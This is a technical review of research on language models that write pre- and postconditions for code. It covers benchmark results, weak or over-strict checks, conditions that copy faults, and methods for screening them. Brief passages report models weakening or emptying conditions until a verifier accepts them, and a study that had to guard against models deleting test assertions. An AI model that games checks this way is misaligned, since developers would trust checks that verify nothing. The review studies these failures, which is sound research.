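These lines require the result to divide `n` and to have no smaller divisor other than 1. They accept the reference solution on all of the problem's tests. But CrossHair, which searches for inputs that violate assertions, reported a bug in this correct solution for `n = 1`. No answer could be right for this input because 1 has no prime factors. The precondition `assert n > 1` would have ruled it out.

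The study used the same 164 Python problems as Endres and colleagues, and gave CrossHair 60 seconds to find a violation in each reference solution. The table shows the share of single attempts that passed each kind of check:

| Model | Tests: postcondition only | Tests: both conditions | CrossHair: postcondition only | CrossHair: both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 86.6% | 89.0% | 13.0% | 81.1% |
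| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 80.5% | 13.4% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 73.6% | 11.5% | 66.7% |

The large gap in the CrossHair columns is partly due to how the study defines success. A specification fails if it allows any input that the reference precondition forbids, even if the postcondition holds for that input. Between 76% and 82% of the bare postconditions failed for this reason. When the researchers added the reference precondition to both kinds of specification, the models that had written both conditions led by only about ten percentage points.

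A test on 31 real bugs gives better evidence that preconditions are useful. For each model, CrossHair found 14 of the bugs when it had both preconditions and postconditions, compared with three to five when it had only postconditions. Most of its alarms pointed to a real bug when it had both, but most were false when it had only postconditions.

One of these programs converts the time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of the clock's hands, and fails after noon. With GPT-5's full contract, CrossHair found the bug at 12:00:00. With only a postcondition, CrossHair reported the meaningless time −1:−1:−1 and stopped there. The buggy and correct programs behave identically for that input, so CrossHair missed the real bug, which the postcondition could have caught.

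Preconditions made little difference to the number of bugs found by Pynguin, a tool that generates random tests. It found six to nine bugs with postconditions alone and seven or eight with both preconditions and postconditions, but a larger share of its alarms were real with both.

A missing precondition should do less harm when conditions run only alongside a project's own tests, as in CodeSpecBench, because developers rarely test meaningless inputs by accident. A precondition that is too narrow is a greater danger in this setting, because some tests deliberately pass an invalid value to check that the function raises the right error. If a generated precondition forbids that value, it raises an `AssertionError` first, and the test fails even though the function is correct.

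The contracts in *Beyond Postconditions* avoid such false alarms by treating a failed precondition as a sign that the contract doesn't apply to the call. As a result, an overly narrow precondition silently leaves valid calls unchecked. *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method for scoring generated specifications, counts the rejection of a valid input against only the precondition's score. The repository scores in CodeSpecBench combine precondition and postcondition results, so they don't show how many false alarms come from preconditions.

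A condition that rejects the reference code isn't always wrong. One function in *Beyond Postconditions* computes an approximate square root to within a given tolerance. The generated postcondition required the error to be smaller than the tolerance, but for the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the function returned 1.5, whose square differs from 2 by exactly 0.25. The researchers reported this to the dataset's developers as an inconsistency between the documentation and the code. In CodeSpecBench, the repaired code is correct by definition, so the same disagreement would count against the condition.

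### Tested and untested explanations

Experiments support two explanations for false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* changed only the request, not the models or problems, so its results show that asking for preconditions prevents many false alarms from a verifier. Zhang and Zhai raised the share of correct condition sets with a grammar guide, which shows that misuse of contract languages causes some of the other false alarms. About a fifth of the sets were still incorrect with the guide. Overreach may account for many of these, but Zhang and Zhai did not report a new breakdown of the causes.

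Other explanations are plausible but untested. A model that sees only the files changed by the repair may not know how the rest of the project uses a function, which could explain the Astropy type check. Researchers could test this by adding the function's callers to the prompt and counting the false alarms again. The toy `add` example in the CodeSpecBench prompt might also encourage type checks, because its precondition contains only type checks. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison with the example removed.

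Their explanation for the poor results on tree puzzles is also uncertain. GPT-5-mini's postconditions passed on 60.8% of the sorting puzzles, but on only 46.2% of the binary-tree puzzles and 22.2% of those about binary search trees, a kind of sorted tree. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of reasoning about recursion and overall structure. But some of the tree postconditions may have failed because the model expected a list instead of a node. Repeating the test with the starter code in the prompt would show how many.

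More capable models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Prasetya and colleagues compared 24 models and found that the proprietary ones did better overall but had slightly higher false negative rates, meaning that their conditions rejected correct results more often. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark of specifications for a program verifier, describes a case with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's complicated postcondition for a programming-contest problem rejected correct solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

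## Conditions that accept faulty code or invalid calls

Requests issue 1724 dates from a time when many projects supported both Python 2 and Python 3. Python 2 had two kinds of text string, and the issue asks the library to convert the name of a request's method, such as `GET`, to the ordinary kind before building the request. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote this postcondition:

```python
def postcondition(original_method, session_obj):
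    if sys.version_info[0] == 2:
        pass
    return True
```

The tests run on Python 3, so Python skips the branch under `if` and the function ends without checking anything. Chen and colleagues describe the skipped branch as the place for the intended check, but in their printed code it contains only `pass`, which does nothing. A call counter in the wrapper would not expose the problem, because the postcondition runs on every call.

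### Checks that cannot fail

In Django issue 12143, two words disable half of a postcondition. Django's admin site lets staff edit several records on one page. Each form field has a name made of a prefix, a number and a label, such as `form-0-id`. Django finds the edited records by matching these names against a regular expression, a search pattern in which some characters have special meanings. The bug was that such characters kept their special meanings when they appeared in the prefix. A dollar sign means "end of the text", so with the prefix `form$` the pattern would match no names. A full stop means "any character", so with the prefix `form.` the pattern would also match names beginning with `formX`.

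Claude's postcondition required every record with a matching name to appear in the result, which catches code that misses records. A further line was meant to catch code that returns too many:

```python
assert found or True
```

This assertion holds for any value of `found`, so a repair that returned extra records would satisfy the postcondition. This specification was one of the weak ones that passed the strict test.

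Models also write empty conditions in contract languages. In *Path2Spec*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SpecGen, a tool that has a model write JML conditions for Java code and revise them until a verifier accepts them. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 25% to 33% of the accepted specifications, depending on the benchmark, had no postcondition or only one that was always true. With DeepSeek-R1, the share was 13% to 19%. One postcondition required the result to lie between the smallest and largest values a Java `int` can hold, which is true of every `int`.

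Huang and colleagues suggest that models weaken or drop constraints on difficult programs until the verifier reports no errors. They were promoting a competing method, and the two models they studied are old. But any process that penalises only false alarms lets a model avoid the penalty in the same way.

### Checks tied to the reported example

Some conditions can fail only on the example in the issue. The SymPy `as_set` postcondition, for instance, specifies the answer to one equation and almost nothing about any other. The strict test does little to discourage such conditions when a trigger test repeats the reporter's example.

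For Astropy issue 14309, Claude instead wrote a postcondition that expresses a general rule. The issue concerns `is_fits`, a function that decides whether a file is in FITS, a format for astronomical data. The postcondition required the function to accept FITS objects and file names with a FITS extension, and to reject other paths. It can therefore catch a wrong answer for a file that the reporter never mentioned. However, a general rule is easier to write for this issue than for the SymPy report.

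### Missing exceptions and limits

A condition can also state a general rule and omit an exception. One puzzle in CodeSpecBench asks whether someone on an endless grid can get from the cell (`sx`, `sy`) to the cell (`fx`, `fy`) in exactly `t` seconds, moving to one of the eight neighbouring cells every second. GPT-5 solved it correctly, but leaving out a type check, its postcondition was:

```python
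def postcondition(sx, sy, fx, fy, t, output):
    min_steps = max(abs(fx - sx), abs(fy - sy))
    assert output == (t >= min_steps)
```

For the input `(1, 2, 1, 2, 1)`, the start and the target are both the cell (1, 2), and the time is one second. The person has to leave the cell and can't get back in time, so the correct answer is `False`. The postcondition calculates a distance of 0 and requires `True` because the time is at least that distance. It therefore accepts a faulty program that returns `True`.

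GPT-5's solution handled this exception with a separate rule that if the distance is 0, the answer is yes unless `t` is 1. The same rule would fix the postcondition. Chen and colleagues present the case as one of incompleteness, but the postcondition also rejects the correct answer, `False`. Any condition that requires one exact value will accept a wrong answer and reject the correct one if that value is wrong.

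In another puzzle, GPT-5's postcondition failed only by being too loose. A list of numbers repeats forever, and the function must return the length of the shortest run that adds up to a target, or −1 if there is none. For `[1, 2, 3]` and a target of 30, the answer is 15, because five copies of the list add up to 30. GPT-5 again solved the problem, but its postcondition checked an answer of −1 by searching only two copies of the list. Those add up to 12, so it accepted −1 for the target of 30. Searching `target // sum(nums) + 2` copies would be enough for any target, since the numbers are all positive.

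Some conditions are marked down for accepting outputs that are labelled incorrect but are actually valid. In one puzzle, the task is to arrange number pairs so that each pair starts with the number that ended the previous one. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) can go in either order. GPT-5-mini's postcondition checked that the result contained the right pairs and that they linked up, but it was marked down for accepting a valid arrangement that differed from the reference answer. Chen and colleagues later removed puzzles with several valid answers for this reason.

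### What incomplete conditions miss

Zhang and Zhai examined what such conditions leave out in code from real projects. They took 50 cases in which a set of postconditions by GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted both the original function and a mutant. In 78%, the set constrained the return value too loosely. In 16%, it did not constrain an object's state, and the remaining 6% were the crashes that count as missed mutants.

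Most of the cases involved simple return values. Single values such as numbers accounted for 34% of all cases, and built-in collections of such values for another 26%. Types defined by the project accounted for only 14%, and types from other libraries for 4%.

One of the functions calculates the distance between two points. Claude's conditions require the result to be a decimal number, to be at least zero, and to equal zero only when the points are the same. These are all true of a distance, but for two different points they accept any positive decimal number. In one mutant, the sum of squares starts at 1 instead of 0 when the points differ. For (0, 0) and (3, 4), the mutant returns √26, or about 5.1, instead of 5, and satisfies all three conditions. GPT-5's conditions also compare the result with the distance formula, which catches the mutant.

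Another example comes from jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. The method reports whether an element of a page contains any block, such as a paragraph. Claude wrote two conditions:

- If the element has no children, the result must be false.
- If the result is true, the element must have a child.

These two conditions are the same requirement in different words. A method that always returned false would satisfy both, so a reader who judged the specification by its number of conditions would overestimate it.

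In one of the other cases, a function set several fields on an object, and the postconditions checked all of them except `_points`, so they missed a mutant that changed that field's initial value. Such gaps are hard to spot by reading the conditions alone, because the missing field doesn't appear in them.

### Which kinds of check catch faults

Endres and colleagues sorted the 900 hand-labelled postconditions that GPT-4 wrote into nine kinds and measured how many mutants each kind caught. Natural mutants come from GPT-3.5's genuine attempts to solve a problem. The last column also includes mutants with deliberate errors.

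| Kind of check | Example | Share of postconditions | Natural mutants caught | All mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | `isinstance(result, int)` | 47.4% | 14% | 27% |
| Numerical bound | `result >= 0` | 30.8% | 23% | 34% |
| Property of every element | `all(c.isalpha() for c in result)` | 8.3% | 23% | 44% |
| Property of one element | `result[0] % 2 == 0` | 12.6% | 39% | 53% |
| Not `None` | `result is not None` | 4.4% | 40% | 50% |
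| Text format | `result.startswith("ab")` | 11.2% | 43% | 57% |
| Property of a collection | `len(result) > len(numbers)` | 27.0% | 45% | 57% |
| If–then rule | `result == False if "A" not in text` | 12.7% | 58% | 64% |
| Arithmetic equality | `result[0] == 2 * number` | 17.5% | 82% | 89% |

(A postcondition can contain several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Endres and colleagues suggest that type checks caught so few mutants because the problems included type hints, which specify the type of value each function should return and made type errors rare. GPT-4 is an old model, so the ranking of the kinds of check is more useful than the exact percentages.

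A kind of check that is weak on average can still catch a particular bug. In a bug in the Java library Apache Commons Math, a method calculated the starting point for a search as d/(d − 2), where d is a property of a probability distribution. For d = 1 this gives −1, but the distribution has no negative values. GPT-4 caught the bug with a simple check that the result was at least zero.

Endres and colleagues found no significant link between the kind of check and whether it was correct, so arithmetic equality checks seem no more likely to be wrong than other kinds. But GPT-4 chose which kind to write, and it may have used equality mainly where the answer was easy to calculate. For a harder function, calculating the expected answer means reimplementing the function. Endres and colleagues noticed more such reimplementations when the prompt included the reference solution.

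Comparing a function with a rewritten version reveals any difference between them, but not which one is wrong. In the grid puzzle, the solution was right and the rewrite was wrong. If a model copies the code it is supposed to check, the condition will contain the same faults and accept the code.

Some strong conditions avoid this by checking a relation that the answer must satisfy. Another Commons Math method should return a line with its direction reversed, but the faulty version kept only about ten digits of the direction. GPT-4's condition caught the bug by requiring the new direction to equal the old one with its sign changed. The prompt contained the faulty code, but the condition did not repeat the steps that had lost the digits.

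### Conditions that copy the fault

Suppose a project's `remove_duplicates` function keeps one copy of each number, and a user reports that it should drop repeated numbers altogether. For the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, three possible conditions would behave as follows:

| Condition | Faulty result `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Repaired result `[1, 3, 4]` |
|---|---|---|
| From the report: `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` | Rejects | Accepts |
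| Too weak: `all(x in numbers for x in result)` | Accepts | Accepts |
| From the faulty code: `set(result) == set(numbers)` | Accepts | Rejects |

The weak condition is useless, but the one copied from the faulty code is harmful because a developer who trusted it would keep the bug and discard a correct repair.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make each mistake. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs were wrong. They gave three models the problem description and one program, without saying whether the program was right, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a contract language for C. They then used the verifier Frama-C to try to prove that the program met the specification. The proof should fail for a wrong program, so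 if it succeeds, the specification is either too weak or "misled", their term for a specification that follows the faulty program.

| Model | Valid syntax | Judged correct | Misled | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. The other specifications had invalid syntax, failed the proof for the wrong reason, could not be classified, or accepted the faulty program. Among those that accepted the faulty program, misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model, by 111 to 74 in total.

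The method for separating the two groups is open to question. Wang and colleagues ran each program with its conditions on up to 40 tests and assigned a label based on the violations. But once a verifier has proved that a program meets its postcondition, a test should normally violate the specification only if the precondition excludes the test's input. It is unclear how such violations identify a copied fault. The hand labels are better evidence, and they support the same main point. Of 150 specifications that people examined, 48 were misled and 27 were weak.

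The totals probably understate how often models copy faults, because a specification that copies a fault counts only if Frama-C can complete the proof. For correct programs with nested loops, Frama-C could prove at most 3% of each model's specifications. On programs without branches, where proofs are easier, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications accepted 29 of the 67 wrong programs for which it wrote valid syntax. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accepted 22 of 72, and GPT-5.5's accepted 9 of 71.

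Having the models derive the conditions from the description before showing them the code barely helped. GPT-5.5's correct specifications rose from 235 to 256, but the other two models did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode, so the same models might do better with it on. They did not test the wrong programs with the description alone, so it isn't known how many of the mistakes came from including the code.

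Research on tests points to the same danger. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote checks for ten real Java bugs from written requirements, without seeing the code. Their checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. But ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the requirements by studying the repairs, so the requirements were probably clearer than a typical bug report.

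Leaving the faulty code out of the prompt can also reduce the number of bugs that the conditions catch. On Defects4J, Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the buggy function and 35 when it didn't. The comments in these projects often left out necessary details, and more of the postconditions compiled when the prompt included the code.

The same danger applies to issue reports, because the CodeSpecBench prompt includes the faulty code. The report at least indicates that something in the code is wrong, which Wang and colleagues' prompts did not. But when the report doesn't describe the correct behaviour, the model may still infer it from the faulty code.

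The CodeSpecBench results put a rough upper limit on how often conditions copied the reported fault. Such a condition would accept the buggy version and reject the fixed one, failing both tests. Claude's specifications failed both on 128 issues, but on 90 issues its wrapper never ran. If those 90 are all among the 128, as the smallest model's results suggest, copied faults can explain at most about 38 of Claude's failures. The same calculation gives limits of about 44 for GPT-5 and 28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true numbers could be much lower, since a condition can fail both tests for other reasons. These counts may miss a few copied faults where the file crashed on the buggy version and so seemed to reject it.

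### Preconditions that admit invalid calls

A precondition that is too weak lets through calls that the function was never meant to handle. In one CodeSpecBench puzzle, the function receives two lists of equal length and may swap the numbers at any position between them. It must return the smallest number of swaps that makes both lists strictly increasing, and the puzzle guarantees that this is possible. GPT-5-mini's postcondition recalculated the answer and rejected all 23 incorrect outputs. Its precondition checked only types, lengths and ranges, so it accepted these lists:

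```python
[1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]
[6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]
```

The two numbers at each position add up to 7, and swapping them doesn't change the sum. If both lists were strictly increasing, the sums would increase too. So no series of swaps can work, and the input breaks the guarantee. The precondition could have detected this by running the same calculation as the postcondition and rejecting any input without a solution.

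A weak precondition, like a missing one, can lead to false alarms. Prasetya and colleagues consider a postcondition that accepts a wrong result more dangerous than a false alarm, because the alarm prompts a developer to investigate and correct the condition, whereas nobody notices a missed bug.

In an experiment with 24 models, preconditions were generally easier to write than postconditions. But only 19 of the 40 tasks had a precondition, and 10 of those preconditions were simple expressions such as "the list is not empty". Only 2 of the 19 required a loop or recursion, while 28 of the 40 postconditions required loops, recursion or nested "for all" rules. The comparison may therefore show only that the preconditions in this collection were simpler. The experiment also used older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

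Chen and colleagues analysed failed puzzle cases in CodeSpecBench and attributed about half to type and range errors (48% for GPT-5-mini and 54% for GPT-OSS-120B). They do not say whether the conditions rejected valid inputs or admitted invalid ones, so these figures do not necessarily contradict the claim above.

Most of these errors were probably rejections of valid cases, since Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by error message, and a condition that wrongly accepts an input produces no message. The overall scores also support this. An average puzzle has about 98 valid and 117 invalid cases. For such a puzzle, GPT-5-mini's acceptance and rejection rates imply about 11 wrongly rejected valid cases and 4 wrongly accepted invalid ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are about 9 and 5.

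Some of the published messages don't fit this explanation. In one, the error is that an entry in a list of hours is text instead of a whole number, which looks like a proper reason to reject an input. The analysis may have included some correct rejections by mistake. Type and range errors could then be common simply because about 80% of the benchmark's invalid inputs have a wrong type, format or range. Either way, the analysis is not evidence that models write weak preconditions, and it doesn't conflict with Prasetya and colleagues' result.

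The swap puzzle needs a rarer and harder kind of precondition, one that relates several inputs to each other. Only 3.4% of the invalid inputs that Chen and colleagues analysed broke a rule of this kind, so a model can do well on the benchmark's invalid inputs while often missing such rules. They did not test preconditions with invalid calls on the repository issues, so a precondition that accepts everything does not lower a model's score there. Nobody has measured how often models write weak preconditions from issue reports.

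## Screening and repairing conditions before a fix exists

A team that has just received a bug report does not yet have the developers' repaired code, which benchmarks use to check conditions. It has the faulty code, the project's existing tests, the report and usually someone who can answer questions. It can run the conditions under the existing tests, check that they reject the reported behaviour, try them on mutants, and ask a person about inputs on which candidate conditions give different results.

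No study has tested this sequence on issue reports. Chen and colleagues had models write conditions from issue reports but used the repaired code to judge the conditions. The closest evidence for the individual steps comes from studies of conditions written from documentation, or for short programs that were usually already correct.

### Running the existing tests

Tests that pass on the current code should normally still pass with the conditions attached. If one fails because of a missing import or a mismatched signature, the connecting code is broken, which can be detected before a fix exists. Missing imports and undefined names alone caused about a third of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's classified failures in CodeSpecBench, so running these tests could probably have found many of them. The tests can also expose an over-restrictive check, such as the one that rejected plain numbers from `frexp`,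 if one of them makes the relevant call. They will not detect weak conditions or wrappers that never run.

The difficulty is behaviour that the repair is meant to change. Take again the report that asks `remove_duplicates` to drop repeated numbers instead of keeping one copy of each. One existing test uses a list without repeats. Another expects `[5]` for `[5, 5]`, and the developers will have to change it along with the code. Four possible conditions would judge the current function's results as follows:

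| Condition | Ordinary test: `[1, 3, 4]` gives `[1, 3, 4]` | Outdated test: `[5, 5]` gives `[5]` | Reported case: `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the report: `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Too weak: `all(x in numbers for x in result)` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| From the faulty code: `set(result) == set(numbers)` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
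| Assumes sorting: `result == sorted(x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If existing tests expect the faulty behavior, discarding every condition that fails one would remove conditions based on the issue report and keep those copied from the faulty code. This problem doesn't appear in SWE-bench because its regression tests exclude any that the fix makes outdated.

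*SpecProbe* describes a similar check for postconditions written from documentation. Its checker runs each postcondition under the existing tests and labels it non-executable, matched or mismatched. For each mismatch, a developer decides whether the code, the condition or the documentation is wrong.

Reviewing mismatched conditions can take a lot of the developer's time. In one study, researchers generated conditions for 500 randomly chosen Java methods, leaving out any that a bug fix had changed. Of the conditions, 119 did not run, 287 matched the code, and 94 conflicted with it. The researchers read all 94 and found that 84 were wrong or too strict. Of the other ten, seven involved ambiguous documentation and three were clear conflicts between documentation and code. The share of useful mismatches should be higher for a function that a bug report has already implicated, but nobody has measured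 it.

### Trying the reported case

The conditions should reject the behaviour the reporter complains about. Most bug reports in SWE-bench Verified include steps to reproduce the problem, but a person or a model must turn these steps into a runnable test, because the trigger tests only become available with the repair.

In the example, this check removes both the weak condition and the one copied from the faulty code. It would also have exposed the precondition for Django issue 14089 that required the bug to be present.

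The condition itself has to reject the reported case, because a check that crashes on every call will also fail on that case. SpecProbe's checker counts a violation only if the function returns normally, so it would label a crash such as SymPy's `as_set` bug non-executable. To handle crashes, the wrapper has to pass the error to the postcondition, and the checker has to count the resulting violation.

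A condition can reject the faulty result and still be wrong about the correct one. If the reporter gives the expected output, a developer can check this without any repaired code by passing that output straight to the postcondition:

```python
postcondition([1, 2, 3, 2, 4], [1, 3, 4])
```

This call should raise no error. It would catch, for example, a postcondition that wrongly required a tuple, but not the condition that assumes sorting, because `[1, 3, 4]` is already in order. A condition that covers only the reporter's example, like the `as_set` postcondition, also passes. Many reports leave out the expected output, and if the function changes a database or an object, someone has to construct the expected state by hand.

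### Mutants and altered outputs

Researchers normally make mutants from a correct function, but here only the faulty one exists. Its mutants are still useful on inputs that the bug does not affect. Suppose a mutant of `remove_duplicates` drops the last number and returns `[1, 3]` for `[1, 3, 4]`. The condition based on the report accepts this result because 1 and 3 each occur once in the input. It also needs to require that every unrepeated number appear in the result.

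Mutants can't show whether anyone wants the behaviour that a condition requires. The condition copied from the faulty code rejects the same mutant, so it would look stronger than the one based on the report. A mutant might even repair the bug by accident. If it correctly dropped repeated numbers, Zhang and Zhai's rule for selecting mutants would still count it as faulty, because it would fail the outdated test for `[5, 5]`. The right condition would then score lower for accepting it. No published study appears to have tested conditions from issue reports on mutants of the unrepaired function.

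Lahiri describes a method that needs no code. It starts from tests that pair an input with a correct output. A good specification should accept each pair but reject it if the output is changed, for instance from `[1, 3, 4]` to `[1, 3]`. Some altered outputs may still be valid, so the method scores a specification by the share of altered outputs it rejects.

Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. In the full evaluation, the automated scores revealed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed. For a bug report, however, the method can use only outputs the reporter supplies and those from existing tests that are still valid.

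### Tests that are expected to fail

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) shows how well tests can expose wrong conditions in Dafny, a programming language with contracts and a built-in verifier. The researchers removed all formal annotations from 110 short programs, leaving the comments and tests. Models then had to write preconditions, postconditions and the extra steps that the verifier needed for its proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel and using error messages from the verifier, succeeded on 108 programs within eight attempts.

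The verifier checks a Dafny test using only the function's conditions, not its code. The test therefore fails if a postcondition is too weak, whereas in Python it would pass. One program returns the position of a value in a list, or −1 if the value isn't there. In one attempt, Claude wrote a postcondition that also allowed results below −1, and the tests exposed it. Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts and found seven like this, in which the code satisfied the conditions but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing.

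Ordinary tests can miss a postcondition that is too strong. The search program's description allows either position 0 or position 3 as the answer when it looks for 3 in `[3, 2, 1, 3]`. Another of Claude's postconditions required the first position, and the ordinary tests passed because the code does return the first one. Faria and colleagues therefore added the claim that the answer must be 0. The verifier should not be able to prove this claim, and if it does, the postcondition is too strong.

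Faria and colleagues compared all the conditions with expert versions by hand and found them equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that were too weak. Tests that were expected to fail revealed all four errors, and Claude corrected them after seeing the resulting messages. But they tried these tests only on the four programs they already knew had errors, so it isn't clear how many unknown mistakes such tests would find.

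Models may also write these tests badly. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found 14 generated tests that disagreed with the intended requirements, 13 of which tested behaviour that should be forbidden. Nine came from one sentence, "A professor cannot teach colleagues", because the model took "colleagues" to mean all other professors. A model that writes both the condition and the test could easily make the same mistake in both.

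### Choosing among several attempts

A model that writes several specifications has more chances to get one right. Zhang and Zhai measured this for GPT-5 in POSTCONDBENCH:

| Attempts | At least one correct set | At least one correct set that rejects every mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 44.6% |

These gains depend on someone recognising the good set. A developer who picks one of the five sets at random still has only a 25.5% chance of getting one that is correct and rejects every mutant. Zhang and Zhai could identify the good set because they had the correct function and its mutants. A team with only a bug report would have to rely on the imperfect checks above.

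SpecProbe tests a way to choose conditions that takes less computation, based on the length of the model's reasoning. A small fine-tuned model generated ten conditions per method, and the two with the shortest reasoning were kept. Of these, 46.2% held on the repaired code, compared with 43.0% of conditions picked at random.

### Asking a person

Two of the four conditions for `remove_duplicates` reject the reported behaviour. These two give different results for the input `[4, 2, 1]`, so someone can choose between them by asking whether the function should return `[4, 2, 1]`. If it should, the condition that assumes sorting is wrong.

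TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, uses questions like this to choose between candidate programs. A model writes both the programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs:

```
score = size of smaller group / size of larger group
```

If five of ten programs pass a test and five fail it, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 1/9, because one of the possible answers would eliminate only one program. The user can also answer that the function is undefined for an input. For a specification, that answer would suggest a missing precondition.

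In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 15 programmers, about half of them from universities. In each of three short tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They had no help with one task, answered yes-or-no questions about two tests in another, and supplied the expected outputs themselves in the third.

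| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The gain in correct answers was statistically significant only for yes-or-no questions. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load. The differences in time could be due to chance. The study design favoured TiCoder somewhat, because Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that were sure to eliminate one or two wrong programs.

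Participants made more mistakes when they had to supply the output than when they judged a proposed one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` correctly accepted it, but half of those who supplied their own answer wrote 3. A mistake like this eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

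They also simulated users who never made mistakes. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4's first choice was right 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer and 83.7% after five. When the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs, they report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, across all the models and both sets of problems. The scores they list for individual models imply a gain of only about 33 points.

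Lahiri argues that questions like these are necessary because only the user can say whether a specification is right. The participants could ask the researchers what a task meant, but a maintainer may be unsure what the person who reported a bug wanted. The relevant input could also be a whole database rather than a short list. If every candidate contains the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it, so the user will not be asked about it. No study has tested whether people can choose between conditions for an issue report by answering such questions.

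### Repairing a condition

A model can often correct a condition after seeing the error message, but it may do so by making the condition fit the bug. SpecProbe therefore asks the model to repair only conditions that failed to run, and leaves mismatches for a developer. In a test on 11,340 conditions written by GPT-4o, one round of repair raised the share that could run from 85.5% to 93.2%, but the share that also held on the fixed code rose only from 45.3% to 48.6%. After five rounds, the figures were 96.7% and 50.0%.

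The repair loop in the Dafny study looks much more successful. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 45.5% of programs at the first attempt and 90.0% within five attempts, but many of the early failures came from missing proof steps rather than wrong conditions. The loop ends when the conditions agree with the code. This made sense in the study because the code was correct, but if the code contained the reported bug, the same loop would favor conditions that describe the bug. Faria and colleagues also had to guard against cheating, such as deleting the test assertions.

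An error message may not show whether to strengthen or loosen a specification. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The generated postcondition was too weak, requiring only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and the precondition was too strict, rejecting valid characters such as `+`. The verifier still accepted the specification. Repairing it means strengthening the postcondition and loosening the precondition.

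Counterexamples provide more specific feedback. Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, asked models to write tests that would break assertions inferred by SpecFuzzer, a tool that, like Daikon, learns from program runs. The tests eliminated up to 11.68% of the invalid assertions. Using them during inference improved precision, the share of reported assertions that are valid, by up to 7% without losing valid ones. *SpecPylot* (2026) refines Python conditions using counterexamples found through symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths to work out inputs that break a condition.

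A counterexample is harder to interpret when the code has a reported bug. If the current code violates a condition on some new input, the condition may be wrong, or the input may trigger the same bug. It would be safer to show that input to a person than to let a model rewrite the condition.

### Training on execution results

Screening can also be done during training, when correct programs are available. Le-Anh and colleagues did this with SpecCoder, a method for training models to insert assertions at intermediate steps and at the end of a program. They started with solutions to programming problems that each passed more than 30 tests, and had a model introduce one-line mistakes. They kept the resulting mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

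A teacher model then added assertions to each correct solution and revised them using the execution results. Le-Anh and colleagues accepted a program only if every assertion held on all the tests that reached it and rejected at least 90% of the mutants that could affect it. They used the accepted programs to train three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024, and tested the models on 150 new problems. The table gives scores before and after training. "Correct" measures how reliably the assertions held on correct runs, and "complete" measures how well they rejected mutants.

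| Model size (parameters) | Intermediate: correct | Intermediate: complete | Postconditions: correct | Postconditions: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.28 → 0.44 | 0.17 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.32 → 0.70 |
| 14 billion | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.77 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.19 → 0.66 |
| 32 billion | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.68 | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

Training mainly made the assertions better at catching faults. The smallest model's postconditions became more than twice as complete but hardly more correct, so false alarms would remain common.

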